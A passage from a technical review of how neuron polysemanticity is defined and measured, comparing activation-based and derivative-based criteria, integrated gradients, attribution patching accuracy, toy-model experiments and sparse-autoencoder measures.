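Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how to divide it among the features. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients credits the whole change in output to $x_1$. Another method, from the economics of cost sharing, switches the features on in every possible order and averages the results, which gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. They also prove that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that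 treats interchangeable features alike. But as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

### Testing one feature at a time

In linear networks the slope is the same everywhere, so Plettscher computes the derivatives exactly. For ReLU networks, the thesis uses integrated gradients with 50 points. The baseline is the input with every feature absent, and the endpoint for each feature has that feature at full strength and all the others absent. Plettscher treats the resulting scores as representative values of the partial derivatives.

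Completeness implies something simpler, although the thesis doesn't draw this conclusion. Along each path only one coefficient changes, so the attributions of all the other features are zero. The remaining attribution must therefore account for the entire change in activation. If $e_i$ is the list of coefficients with feature $i$ at 1 and the rest at 0, then

$$IG_i \approx n(m(e_i)) - n(m(0))$$

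The score is approximately the activation with the feature alone minus the activation at the baseline, regardless of the slopes in between. For 32 features, one could therefore get the scores for every neuron without computing derivatives, by running the network 33 times, once at the baseline and once with each feature alone.

If the neuron is silent at the baseline, the second term is zero and the score equals the activation with the feature alone. An inhibitory feature then scores zero, because there is no activity for it to reduce. In this case, a procedure meant to implement the sensitivity definition tests the activation definition instead.

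For the example neuron, the scores are 2 for a, 0 for b and 0.1 for c. With a threshold of 0.8, only a counts, while Definition 9 also includes b. Plettscher's measure of polysemanticity falls from 1.8 to 2.1 / 2 = 1.05. The new value is the reciprocal of Jermyn and colleagues' monosemanticity score for the same neuron. The same relation holds for every ReLU neuron that is silent at the baseline but fires for at least one feature. Plettscher set that score aside because it counts features by whether they activate the neuron.

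With a bias of 1 instead, the neuron's activation at the baseline is 1. Adding b takes the pre-activation to −0.5 and the activation to zero, so b now scores −1. This is still smaller in magnitude than its weight of −1.5, because the activation reaches zero when b is at two thirds of its full strength. In general, an inhibitory feature can't lower the activation by more than its baseline value. With a bias of 0.1, b would score only −0.1, although its weight is the same in all three neurons.

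How much this affects the thesis depends on how many neurons are active at its baseline. The empty list of features passes through an encoder, a small network that compresses the features into the input, and then through layers whose neurons can have biases. Some neurons are therefore probably active at the baseline and others inactive, but Plettscher doesn't report how many. The measurements on ReLU networks therefore mix two criteria to an unknown degree, while those on linear networks use only the sensitivity definition.

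The scores are also measured on inputs that hardly ever occur in the neuron's training data. In one of the ReLU experiments there are 32 features, each present with an average probability of 0.3, so a sample contains about 9.6 of them on average. If every feature had a probability of exactly 0.3, only about one sample in 6,600 would contain just one feature.

### Features that only work together

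Inhibitory features aren't the only ones that this procedure misses. Take the neuron

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

When only a or only b is present, the pre-activation and activation are both zero. Both features therefore score zero when tested one at a time, and Plettscher's rule for neurons without any nonzero score gives the neuron a polysemanticity of 0. But when both features are present, the activation is 1, the derivative with respect to each is 1, and removing either feature reduces the activation to zero. Definition 9 correctly includes both. Such neurons need not be unusual, since a detector for the digit eight could work this way, with one loop as a and the other as b.

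The problem is the choice of endpoints, not integrated gradients. If the path runs from the input with no features to the input with both, the neuron is inactive for the first half and active for the second. The average slope is 0.5 for each feature, so each gets a score of 0.5.

Researchers in sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's output depends on its inputs, have long warned against changing one factor at a time. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) describes the usual procedure, in which an analyst starts from the middle of the input range and moves each factor separately to its extremes. With ten factors, all the points tested lie inside a ball that fills a quarter of one percent of the space of possible inputs. According to the paper, the procedure is perfunctory unless the model is known to be linear. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of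 the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of a battery model, adds that the procedure can't detect interactions because it never varies several factors together.

Plettscher starts from a corner of the range instead of the middle, but covers just as little of it. If each of 32 features is either present or absent, there are about 4.3 billion combinations, and testing one feature at a time covers 33 of them.

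### Better ways to measure sensitivity

A researcher can instead sample many inputs and compute the derivatives at each. Plettscher considered this, with either the mean or the maximum as the final score, but preferred integrated gradients as the clearer approach. The maximum absolute derivative approximates Definition 9 more closely than the mean does, because it detects a steep slope if even one sample lands on it. But it can depend on a single odd sample, and it never decreases as the researcher draws more samples.

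The mean measures how sensitive the neuron is on typical inputs. If the features feed directly into a neuron, the mean absolute derivative for each feature is the size of its weight times the fraction of samples in which the neuron is active. The neuron that fires for one input in 20,000 therefore scores 0.00005 for each feature instead of 1, which seems much more reasonable. Within such a neuron, the fraction is the same for every feature, so it cancels out of Plettscher's ratio, and the example neuron gets 1.8 again.

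Taking absolute values before averaging is important because positive and negative effects can otherwise cancel, as *Computing derivative-based global sensitivity measures using polynomial chaos expansions* (2014) explains. The paper gives the mean absolute and the mean squared derivative as alternatives to the plain average. Effects can't cancel in a neuron that the features feed directly, because each weight has only one sign. They can in a later layer, for example in a neuron that fires when exactly one of a and b is present. There, a raises the activation when b is absent and lowers it when b is present, so the plain average could be zero even though a matters on every input.

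Sampling also requires choosing which inputs to use. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) note in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* that measures of sensitivity across the whole input range generally require a probability distribution over the inputs, and that a local measure needs no distribution but applies only to one point. If the data are artificial, the researcher has already chosen a distribution, and using it for the test would produce samples with a realistic number of features.

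Derivatives are unnecessary if the researcher can simply switch features on and off. For each sampled input, one records the activation with feature $i$ absent and again with it present, leaving everything else unchanged. This is a special case of the "elementary effect" in the Morris method, which *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a comparative case study* (2024) defines as

$$EE_i = \frac{F(x_1, \dots, x_i + \Delta, \dots, x_k) - F(x_1, \dots, x_i, \dots, x_k)}{\Delta}$$

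Setting $\Delta = 1$ takes a feature from absent to fully present. Kinks and saturation then cause no trouble, because the result does not depend on the slope in between. This requires an additional run of the network for every feature and sample, whereas a single backward pass yields a neuron's derivatives with respect to all features. For networks as small as those in the thesis, the extra computation hardly matters.

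A different baseline can also reveal inhibition, but it misses other features. If the test starts with every feature present and removes one at a time, the example neuron starts at 0.6. Removing feature a lowers the activation by 0.6 and removing feature b raises it by 1.5, so with a threshold of 0.8 the neuron represents b but not a. The table compares the scores from these tests, ignoring their signs. For the average, each feature is present at full strength in half of the inputs, independently of the others.

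| Test | a | b | c | b, if the bias is 1 | a or b in ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest derivative anywhere | 2 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Add one feature to the empty input | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Remove one feature from the full input | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Average effect of switching the feature | 1.28 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.5 |
| Largest effect of switching the feature | 2 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1 |

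No single baseline works for every neuron. Starting from the full input works for the conjunction, but it fails for a neuron that is fully activated by either of two features. If the neuron computes $\min(1, a + b)$, removing either feature from the full input leaves the activation unchanged, while adding either to the empty input raises it by 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that conveys no signal and gives an output near zero. This is sensible for explaining why an output is high. But if we test one feature at a time from such a baseline, the inhibitory features of a ReLU neuron will score close to zero.

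Integrated gradients from the empty baseline to realistic inputs would be an improvement, since they give b its full −1.5 when a and b occur together. But they still miss cases in which b suppresses the neuron completely. For example, when $a = 0.7$ and $b = 1$, the pre-activation is negative along the entire path, so both features get an attribution of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between features.

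Switching features on and off in realistic inputs is therefore the most direct test of the sensitivity definition, at least where the features are known. The largest effect shows whether a feature can matter, and the average effect shows how much it usually does. For b in the example neuron, the largest effect is 1.5, which is above the threshold, and the average is 0.78, which is below it. Reporting only one of them would hide this important difference.

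### How well derivatives predict real changes

In large networks, testing every change directly often takes too much computation. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that an intervention requires a separate run for each component, while a single backward pass gives the derivatives for all components. Several recent studies have compared the two methods, though most examine how changing a component affects the network's output, not how a feature affects a neuron. The mathematical question in both cases is whether the slope at one point, multiplied by the size of the step, predicts the actual change.

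The most encouraging result is also the closest to Definition 9. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method that learns one list of features for the input of a layer in a language model and another for its output. The researchers computed the derivative of each output feature with respect to each input feature, then lowered the input feature by 1 and measured the change in the output feature. This was a substantial step, since the typical value of an input feature was 2.5. In Pythia-410m, the derivative predicted the size of the change almost exactly for 97.7 percent of 10 million pairs. In most of the failures, the derivative was near zero but the actual change was large, usually because the step crossed a threshold.

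This figure probably makes the derivative look more reliable than it is. The researchers included only pairs in which both features were active at the start, which excludes outputs that are off but could be switched on, where a zero derivative is most misleading. Their training method also penalised large derivatives, which they found made the relationships more linear.

The accuracy of derivative-based estimates varies widely for other components. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another input and measures how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates that change by multiplying the derivative by the difference between the two activations. *RelP* (2025) reports how well these estimates correlate with the real effects on a task in which GPT-2 must predict which name comes next. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.979 for the outputs of attention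 layers but 0.195 for the outputs of the layers that contain the neurons. In GPT-2 large, the correlation for the neuron-containing layers was 0.006. Changing the rules for passing derivatives back through the network raised these two low correlations to 0.992 and 0.956.

An estimate can even have the wrong sign. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two methods in models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, the correlation between them was 0.946. In π0.5, the effect predicted from the derivatives for changing the direction in an instruction was the largest positive effect of the changes tested, but the actual effect was negative. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026), the rank correlation between the size of a component's gradient and the effect of removing it was 0.72 for a toy reversal task but 0.27 for a toy sorting task, and −0.18 in one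 of the sorting runs.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) investigated the source of the errors in 14 combinations of models and tasks, looking at the five components with the largest real effects in each. The estimates' average error ranged from 7 to 69 percent of the spread of real effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by its real effect but only 27th by its estimate. The main cause was the curvature of the network after the component, not the curvature of the component's own activation function. The two kinds of curvature were almost uncorrelated, and correcting for the component's own curvature made the estimates much worse. So even if a neuron is linear around the current input, its derivative can still poorly predict what happens several layers later.

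Averaging derivatives along a path often helps. For GPT-2 on the same naming task, integrated gradients with ten points reduced the error Zhang and Wang measured from 18.1 to 3.3 percent. Their own method, which also accounts for how the slope changes at five points along the path, reduced it to 3.0 percent. But on a test of factual knowledge in Pythia-410M, integrated gradients reduced the error only from 68.7 to 63.9 percent. By completeness, a path with enough points should reproduce the real effect, so either ten points were far too few or much of the error had another source.

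Completeness also limits what an estimate's agreement with an intervention can prove. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), simple gradient estimates of the effect of setting a component to its average had the wrong direction in three of five training runs. The paper then used integrated gradients along a path that changes only that component. By completeness, this estimate equals the real effect, except for the error from using a finite number of points. The calculation is therefore correct, but its agreement with the intervention isn't independent evidence for anything.

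The choice of baseline matters as much in these studies as it does for the example neuron. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) studied a model of the fruit fly's visual system with 604 types of connection. It replaced the signal through each type, one at a time, with its average over other stimuli, and compared the effects with gradient estimates. Estimates designed for this replacement had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the real effects. Estimates designed for setting a connection to zero correlated at only 0.13 with the same effects, although they correlated at about 0.89 with the effects of setting connections to zero. Both kinds of estimate identified the 20 most important connections well, so the wrong baseline affected the estimated sizes of the effects more than the selection of the top 20.

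Integrated gradients did worse than the simple estimates in Dhawan's comparison, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.39 for the two behaviours tested, against 0.88 and 0.86. The integration path scaled all the connections together, while the real interventions changed one at a time. Plettscher's measurements have the opposite mismatch, since the path changes one feature at a time but real inputs contain many.

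Some researchers have responded by building the intervention into the definition. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) presents a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms and uses derivatives to judge their importance. The paper lists this use of derivatives as a possible reason for the method's instability, since such estimates become unreliable under saturation. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) presents a later method for the same purpose, which defines a part of the network as unimportant for an input to the extent that one can ablate it, fully or partially, without changing the output.

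## Experiments on small networks with known features

Researchers can compare the two definitions most clearly in toy networks, which are small networks that work on artificial data. They design the features themselves, so they can present each one alone or in any combination and record how every neuron responds.

*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) includes two toy networks, built by hand rather than trained, that recognise which quadrant of the plane a point lies in. In one, four first-layer neurons detect whether x and y are positive or negative. The second-layer neuron for the upper right quadrant fires when the detectors for positive x and positive y are active, and negative weights suppress it when either coordinate is negative. The other network has only three first-layer neurons, and all three are inactive at one corner of a square around the origin. The neuron for that corner's quadrant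 therefore has a bias that makes it fire when the first-layer neurons are nearly inactive.

It seems natural to say that this last neuron represents its quadrant. But if we list the three first-layer responses as the features instead, the neuron represents none of them on the comparative reading of the activation definition, because each can only lower its activation. Under the sensitivity definition, it represents all three. Even with complete knowledge of a network, what a neuron represents depends on the definition and on the list of features.

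### Counting the features that make a neuron fire

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) was an early attempt to measure and increase monosemanticity. The data had 512 features, each present with a probability of 1 in 64, so a sample contained eight on average. A feature that was present had a random coefficient between 0 and 1. A fixed random projection compressed the 512 coefficients into 64 numbers, and the network had to recover the coefficients from them. The network had one hidden layer, usually of 1,024 ReLU neurons. In one variation, it had to output a different random compression of the features, and in another, the absolute differences between two sets of coefficients.

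If $h(F_j)$ is a neuron's activation when only feature $j$ is present, at full strength, their monosemanticity score is

$$r = \frac{\max_j h(F_j)}{\delta + \sum_j \max(0, h(F_j))}$$

The constant $\delta$ is $10^{-10}$ and only prevents division by zero. A neuron that fires for a single feature scores 1, and one that fires equally for four features scores 0.25. Jermyn and colleagues called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999, a cut-off they described as arbitrary.

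They first found that networks with the same error could differ greatly in how many monosemantic neurons they had. Higher learning rates, which mean larger steps in training, produced more monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate in one comparison, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the most polysemantic neurons had positive biases.

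Jermyn and colleagues therefore started training with the biases shifted down by 1, far enough below zero that no neuron fires at first. A network can't learn while none of its neurons fire, so they also pulled the biases slightly towards zero until neurons began to fire, and turned this pull off for the second half of training. With this change, the networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, with a similar error. Across a range of feature frequencies, a sufficiently negative starting bias made 30 to 50 percent of the neurons monosemantic, or 0.6 to 1 monosemantic neuron per feature. The method was less reliable when the network had to compute absolute differences, and in that case it also needed a high learning rate or a weaker pull on the biases.

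Adding neurons also helped. The networks that started with negative biases had slightly lower error than the others when there were more neurons than features, but slightly higher error with 256 to 512 neurons. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively concluded that polysemanticity compensates for a network having too few neurons for its task.

A small group of polysemantic neurons remained after the intervention. There were about 33 of them in the networks with 32 input dimensions, 65 in those with 64, and about 130 in those with 128. They fired for many features, had positive biases, and together computed a roughly linear function that adjusted the confidence of the network's output.

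The score makes the activation definition easy to apply, but presenting features one at a time can't reveal which features inhibit a neuron that a negative bias already keeps silent. The experiments therefore show that the intervention reduced the number of features that make a neuron fire, but not whether it reduced the number that inhibit one.

### Counting the features that influence a neuron

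Plettscher wanted a score that would include inhibitory features and considered three ways to turn a neuron's derivatives into a number. Counting the derivatives above a threshold requires choosing the threshold. Entropy, which measures how evenly the derivatives are spread over the features, doesn't distinguish a neuron with one feature from a neuron with none. The thesis therefore divides the sum of the absolute derivatives by the largest of them:

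$$P(n) = \frac{\sum_i \left|\partial n/\partial f_i\right|}{\max_j \left|\partial n/\partial f_j\right|}$$

A neuron with $k$ equally strong influences has a derivative score of $k$, whatever their signs. The reciprocal of Jermyn and colleagues' score is likewise $k$ for a neuron that fires equally for $k$ features. For the example neuron, the reciprocal is 1.05 and the derivative score is 1.8 when the neuron is active, and the difference is due entirely to b.

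The table compares the two counts for this neuron and three others, each with a, b and c as its possible features.

| Neuron | Features counted by firing | Features counted by derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(2a − 1.5b + 0.1c) | 1.05 | 1.8 |
| ReLU(a − b) | 1 | 2 |
| ReLU(a + b − 1) | undefined | 2 |
| ReLU(2a + 5) | 2.43 | 1 |

In the last row, counting by firing gives the higher number. The neuron depends only on a, but its bias makes it output 5 for b alone and for c alone, so the total is 17 and the largest activation is 7. Jermyn and colleagues' score therefore follows the absolute reading of "fires strongly", and a positive bias lowers it even if most features have no influence on the neuron. This could affect the scores of the 65 neurons that stayed polysemantic, since they had positive biases. Those neurons probably depend on many features, given the linear function they compute,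 but we can't tell from the score alone how much of their firing is due to the features.

Counting by derivatives has the opposite weakness, because it adds up influences that may be too small to matter. Here is a rough calculation for the network with 512 features and 64 input dimensions. Suppose a neuron's input weights point exactly along the random direction assigned to one feature, and that this feature raises the pre-activation by 1. The other 511 directions overlap with this one by chance, so each of those features shifts the pre-activation up or down, by about 0.1 on average. The largest upward shift is typically just under 0.4. With a bias of −0.4, the neuron therefore does not activate when any other feature is presented alone, and it gets a perfect monosemanticity score of 1. But the sizes of the other 511 derivatives add up to about 51, so the derivative score is about 52.

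Neither number describes the neuron well. The neuron clearly detects one feature, and a threshold of 0.5 would identify only that feature under both definitions. But the other features aren't negligible, because a typical sample contains about eight of them and together they shift the pre-activation by about 0.2. A list of the strongest influences, with their signs, and an estimate of the combined effect of the rest would be more informative than either score.

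### Pruning and polysemanticity

In a thesis, Plettscher used the derivative score to study pruning. Plettscher expected pruning to increase polysemanticity, because fewer neurons would have to represent the same features.

The data came from two auxiliary networks. The first, the Feature Model, had random weights, and the activations of its hidden neurons served as the features. For each sample, Plettscher drew random feature coefficients and searched for an input that produced hidden activations close to those coefficients. The Feature Model's output for that input, a pair of numbers, became the correct answer. The second network, an encoder, compressed the feature coefficients into a shorter list of numbers. The network under study received that list and had to predict the correct answer.

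Plettscher ran six experiments, two with purely linear networks and four with ReLU networks. In each, he trained a large network for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), removed the neurons with the smallest average incoming weights, and trained the remaining network for another 50 epochs. The heaviest pruning removed at least about 70 percent of the network's parameters. A second network in each experiment used dropout, which temporarily switches off a random half of the hidden neurons at each training step. The table shows how polysemanticity changed after heavy pruning and retraining.

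| Network | Features | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 32 | 10 | 160 | no clear change | small fall |
| Linear | 64 | 10 | 384 | rise of over 5% | slight fall |
| ReLU | 16 | 5 | 96 | no clear change | no clear change |
| ReLU | 32 | 10 | 160 | fall of about 5% | fall of 11% |
| ReLU | 64 | 10 | 384 | fall | no clear trend |
| ReLU | 128 | 10 | 768 | fall | fall |

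Pruning had no consistent effect on polysemanticity, although it lowered it more often than it raised it. Plettscher suggests that pruning may remove neurons whose features matter little, so the remaining neurons don't need to represent those features. Training itself often lowered polysemanticity, but not always. In the ReLU experiment with 64 features, polysemanticity rose by about 6 percent during training without dropout and fell by about 19 percent with dropout.

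These results are weak evidence about pruning. For each experiment, the thesis reports one network with dropout and one without, with no repetitions from different random starting weights. In the second linear experiment, polysemanticity dropped by about 7 percent when the share of removed parameters went from 16 to 18 percent. If such a small change in pruning can have that effect, a difference of 5 percent between two networks could easily be chance. The fall of 11 percent is more suggestive, but it also comes from a single network. A study of this size can show that a method works and that a strong, uniform effect is unlikely, but it can't establish or explain a small effect.

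In the two linear experiments, the derivative score also depends partly on an arbitrary choice of axes. Rotating a hidden layer's activations and reversing the rotation in the next layer leaves every output unchanged, but it changes which features influence which neuron, and therefore the score. A ReLU prevents most such rotations because it acts on each neuron separately.

Plettscher also wanted the networks to be as monosemantic as possible before pruning, but the data made this difficult. In Jermyn and colleagues' experiments, monosemantic neurons began to disappear when the ratio of features in a sample to input dimensions reached about 0.25, and almost none were left at a ratio of 2. The average ratio was about 0.96 in five of the thesis's experiments and 1.28 in the sixth. The comparison is only approximate because the networks and scores differ, but it suggests that most neurons were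 already polysemantic before pruning.

To check that the networks represented the features at all, the thesis uses a measure called total feature dimensionality. For each neuron, a total of 1 is divided among the features in proportion to the neuron's derivatives. The thesis adds up each feature's shares over all neurons, caps the sum at 1 and averages over the features. The unpruned networks scored between 0.95 and 0.99. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because with 160 hidden neurons and 32 features, the sums average 5 before the cap. A network could score 1 even if every neuron responded weakly to every feature.

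The thesis never calculates Jermyn and colleagues' score for its networks, so it doesn't show how often the two definitions disagree after training. Its ReLU measurements can't show this either, because they test one feature at a time from an empty baseline and so miss most inhibition. An experiment that could show it would take little compute. It would involve training one network, calculating both scores for every neuron, and comparing them with the effects of switching features on and off in realistic samples.

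### Two features on one neuron by accident

The usual explanation of polysemanticity is that a network has more features than neurons. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues showed that it can also arise by accident, even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. They call this incidental polysemanticity.

The toy network encodes $n$ features in $m$ hidden neurons, where $m \geq n$, and then reconstructs them. The output has a ReLU, but the hidden neurons don't, so their activations can be negative. Each training input contains exactly one feature. Training also penalises the total size of the hidden activations, which encourages the network to use few neurons for each feature.

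At the start, every feature has small random weights to all the hidden neurons. The pressure to reconstruct a feature increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty reduces all weights at the same constant rate. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink, until each feature is left with a single neuron, usually the one to which it had the largest initial weight.

Two features can end up with the same neuron. If their weights have the same sign, each feature causes a false signal in the other's output, and training drives one of them off the neuron. If the weights have opposite signs, the false signal is negative and the output's ReLU removes it, so nothing pushes the features apart. Two given features have the same largest neuron with a probability of $1/m$, and their weights have opposite signs half the time. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore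 about

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{m} \cdot \frac{1}{2} \approx \frac{n^2}{4m}$$

Lecomte and colleagues tested the formula with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the results followed it fairly closely. It predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in the smallest network and four in the largest. Adding neurons therefore reduces incidental polysemanticity only slowly, and even sixteen neurons per feature don't eliminate it.

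A typical neuron of this kind outputs about 1 for one feature and −1 for the other. Whether it is polysemantic depends on whether the negative response counts. Jermyn and colleagues' score excludes negative activations, so it gives this neuron a perfect 1 and would not detect polysemanticity in such neurons. The derivative score gives 2. Lecomte and colleagues define polysemantic neurons as ones that "activate for" unrelated features, so they must count an output of −1 as activation.

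Large negative activations should count as strong firing in this network, because the sign of a hidden neuron's activation is only a convention here, as it is in gated neurons. If only positive activations counted, the feature that the neuron represents would depend on that arbitrary choice. When "fires strongly" means a large output of either sign, the neuron represents two features under both definitions.

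Shi and colleagues show with a worked example that the next layer can use both responses. Suppose a neuron outputs $f_1 - f_2$, where each feature independently has strength 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. One ReLU can recover $f_1$ from the positive outputs and another can recover $f_2$ from the negative ones. They fail only when both features are present and cancel out, which happens with probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.05$, the two ReLUs recover about 95 percent of each feature's variance, while the best linear readout recovers half.

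If the neuron itself had a ReLU, $f_2$, like b in the example neuron, could lower the activation but could not be read from it. The definitions would then disagree for a good reason, because the negative weight would only interfere with the detection of $f_1$.

The formula also depends on the rule of one feature per input. If two colliding features often occurred together, they would cancel out and increase the network's error, so training would tend to separate them. Lecomte and colleagues consider the rule fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely occur together, but they acknowledge that the result is sensitive to it.

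### Measures that describe a whole layer

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measured how much of a layer each feature occupies. If $W_i$ is the list of weights from feature $i$ to all the neurons in the layer, the feature's capacity is

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

A feature's capacity is 1 if its direction is perpendicular to every other feature's direction, and it shrinks as the directions overlap more. The capacities of all the features add up to at most the number of neurons. Shi and colleagues show that capacity is the same quantity as the "feature dimensionality" in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

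Scherlis and colleagues used capacity to explain when features share neurons. A network benefits from giving more capacity to the features that reduce its error most. In their toy model, the most important features each get a full dimension, less important ones share dimensions, and the least important get none. Sharing helps only if the features' values have heavy tails, as they do when features are usually absent.

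One limitation of capacity for choosing between the two definitions is that it squares the overlaps and so loses the direction of an effect. If a layer consists of one neuron with weights of 1 and 1 for two features, each feature has a capacity of one half, and the same is true with weights of 1 and −1. But the sign matters with a ReLU and no bias, because the neuron with weights of 1 and 1 fires for either feature, while the one with weights of 1 and −1 fires for only one of them. Ignoring the sign makes sense in the model that Scherlis and colleagues analysed mathematically, because its neurons square their input, so a negative pre-activation gives the same output as a positive one of the same size.

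Capacity also describes the layer, not its individual neurons. Scherlis and colleagues note that rotating the weights doesn't change it. In Shi and colleagues' example of two neurons whose features are rotated by 45 degrees, both features therefore keep a capacity of 1, although each neuron depends equally on both. This is a problem for *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025), which takes high capacity and low similarity between the weights of different neurons as signs that neurons are more dedicated to single features. Both indicators have ideal values for this completely mixed pair, since the similarity between the two neurons' weights is zero.

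*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reports another blind spot, which results from a different formula. Its version of feature dimensionality uses the squared length $W_i \cdot W_i$ as the numerator and gives the full value of 1 to a feature whose weights are only a millionth as large as those of the other two features in the example. The capacity formula gives that feature about $2 \times 10^{-12}$. The difference also affects a new regime that the paper describes, in which 160 features share 20 dimensions. Each feature has a dimensionality of about 0.08, below the cut-off of 0.1 for ordinary superposition, but the reported lengths of the weights imply a capacity of about 0.11, above the cut-off.

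Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, wanted a measure that doesn't require known features. They first train a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that describes a layer's activations as a combination of a few units from a large set. Ideally, each unit corresponds to one feature. They then work out each unit's share $p_i$ of the total activation across many inputs and calculate the number of "effective features":

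$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

The measure counts four equally active units as four features. If one unit accounts for 97 percent of the activation and three others for 1 percent each, it gives about 1.2 features. In toy networks, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition.

This measure uses activations because, as Bereska and colleagues point out, a unit can have large weights and still never fire. A measure based on weights worked only in their simplest toy models. The sensitivity definition has the same problem as weights if it counts a steep derivative on inputs that never occur. The activation-based measure decreased when they trained networks with dropout, but that doesn't mean each neuron became more monosemantic, because a layer can carry fewer features while spreading each over more neurons.

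### When a match ignores the sign

Sparse autoencoders can represent the two directions of a neuron with two units, one for each. A feature that gives a negative output then has a unit that fires for it, so the activation definition doesn't miss it. But this doesn't always happen, as Bal found in a toy network that compressed 32 features into eight dimensions. The network dropped the ten least important features and represented some of the other 22 in pairs with opposite directions.

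Bal matched each of the 22 features to the unit whose direction was closest to the feature's, ignoring the sign, as researchers commonly do. By this standard, a good sparse autoencoder found all 22. But for two of them, the matched unit never fired when the feature was present. In a poorly trained autoencoder, this happened for 17 of the 22. Some of these units pointed almost exactly along their feature's line.

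In the good autoencoder, the definitions disagreed because of the opposite pairs of features. One feature in a pair makes the unit fire, and the other pushes the unit's pre-activation below zero. Under the activation definition, the unit represents only the first feature. Under the sensitivity definition, it can represent both, since the second feature can reduce the activation caused by the first.

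Bal then intervened on such units. Setting a unit to zero did not affect the second feature's output, because the unit was already at zero, but changing its value in the appropriate direction altered that output strongly and selectively. A unit can therefore be useful for controlling a feature even if it is useless for detecting it.

### Inhibition with a purpose and inhibition as noise

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes small networks in which some inhibitory weights serve a purpose. If every inhibitory weight did, leaving inhibitory features off the list would clearly be a mistake. The networks compute whether a logical formula is true, and the formula's clauses require certain inputs, such as $x_3$ and $x_4$, to be 1 together. Some hidden neurons have positive weights to the output and provide evidence that the formula is true, while others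 have negative weights and provide evidence that it is false.

If a neuron of the second kind had positive weights for both $x_3$ and $x_4$, it would fire strongly when the clause is satisfied and push the network towards the wrong answer. The trained networks tend to avoid this by giving the two inputs opposite weights in such neurons, so that their effects cancel when both are 1. A researcher who recorded only the input that makes the neuron fire would miss why it stays inactive when both are 1.

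In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied the effective weights between features in a network that stores 100 features in 20 dimensions. Some weights reduce the network's error. Others, which they call interference weights, exist only because the features overlap in superposition, and they increase the error or leave it unchanged. When the researchers trained a second network from a different random start, the useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

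An interference weight still changes what a neuron does, so the sensitivity definition rightly counts it if the change is large enough. But someone who wants to know what the network has learned to do would want to exclude it. In the simple toy network, a threshold on weight size separated useful weights from interference weights fairly well, because the useful ones were larger. In a more realistic network with 128 features in 16 dimensions, their sizes overlapped, so no threshold could separate them completely. A more principled test is to remove one weight at a time and measure the change in the network's error, but this is impractical for a large network with millions of features because the number of weights to test grows with the square of the number of features.

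## What strong activation shows in trained networks

Researchers who study a trained network don't have a complete list of features to switch on and off, so they often begin by recording how a neuron responds to ordinary images or texts, without altering the inputs or the network. In their course notes *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) give the common starting question as "what input causes this neuron to fire most strongly?" This question applies the activation definition as a method for finding which feature a neuron represents.

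### From top examples to a score

Researchers run a large dataset through the network, record a neuron's activation on every input and keep the few dozen inputs that activate it most. They label the neuron with whatever these inputs share. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version in which Zhou and colleagues took the 60 images that activated a neuron most and asked people to interpret them. If people labelled 50 of the 60 images "lamp", the neuron scored 0.83, and any neuron scoring above 0.75 counted as an object detector. For language models, the inputs are text excerpts, and another language model often writes the label.

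Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human interpreters with a labelled dataset. They studied convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, so one neuron produces a map of activations. Their dataset marks which pixels belong to each of about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For each neuron, they find the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions. They enlarge the map to the size of the image, mark the region $M$ above the threshold, and compare it with the region $L$ that carries a concept's label:

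$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

The sums run over the images, and IoU stands for "intersection over union". The neuron gets the label of the concept with the highest score, and it counts as a detector if that score exceeds 0.04.

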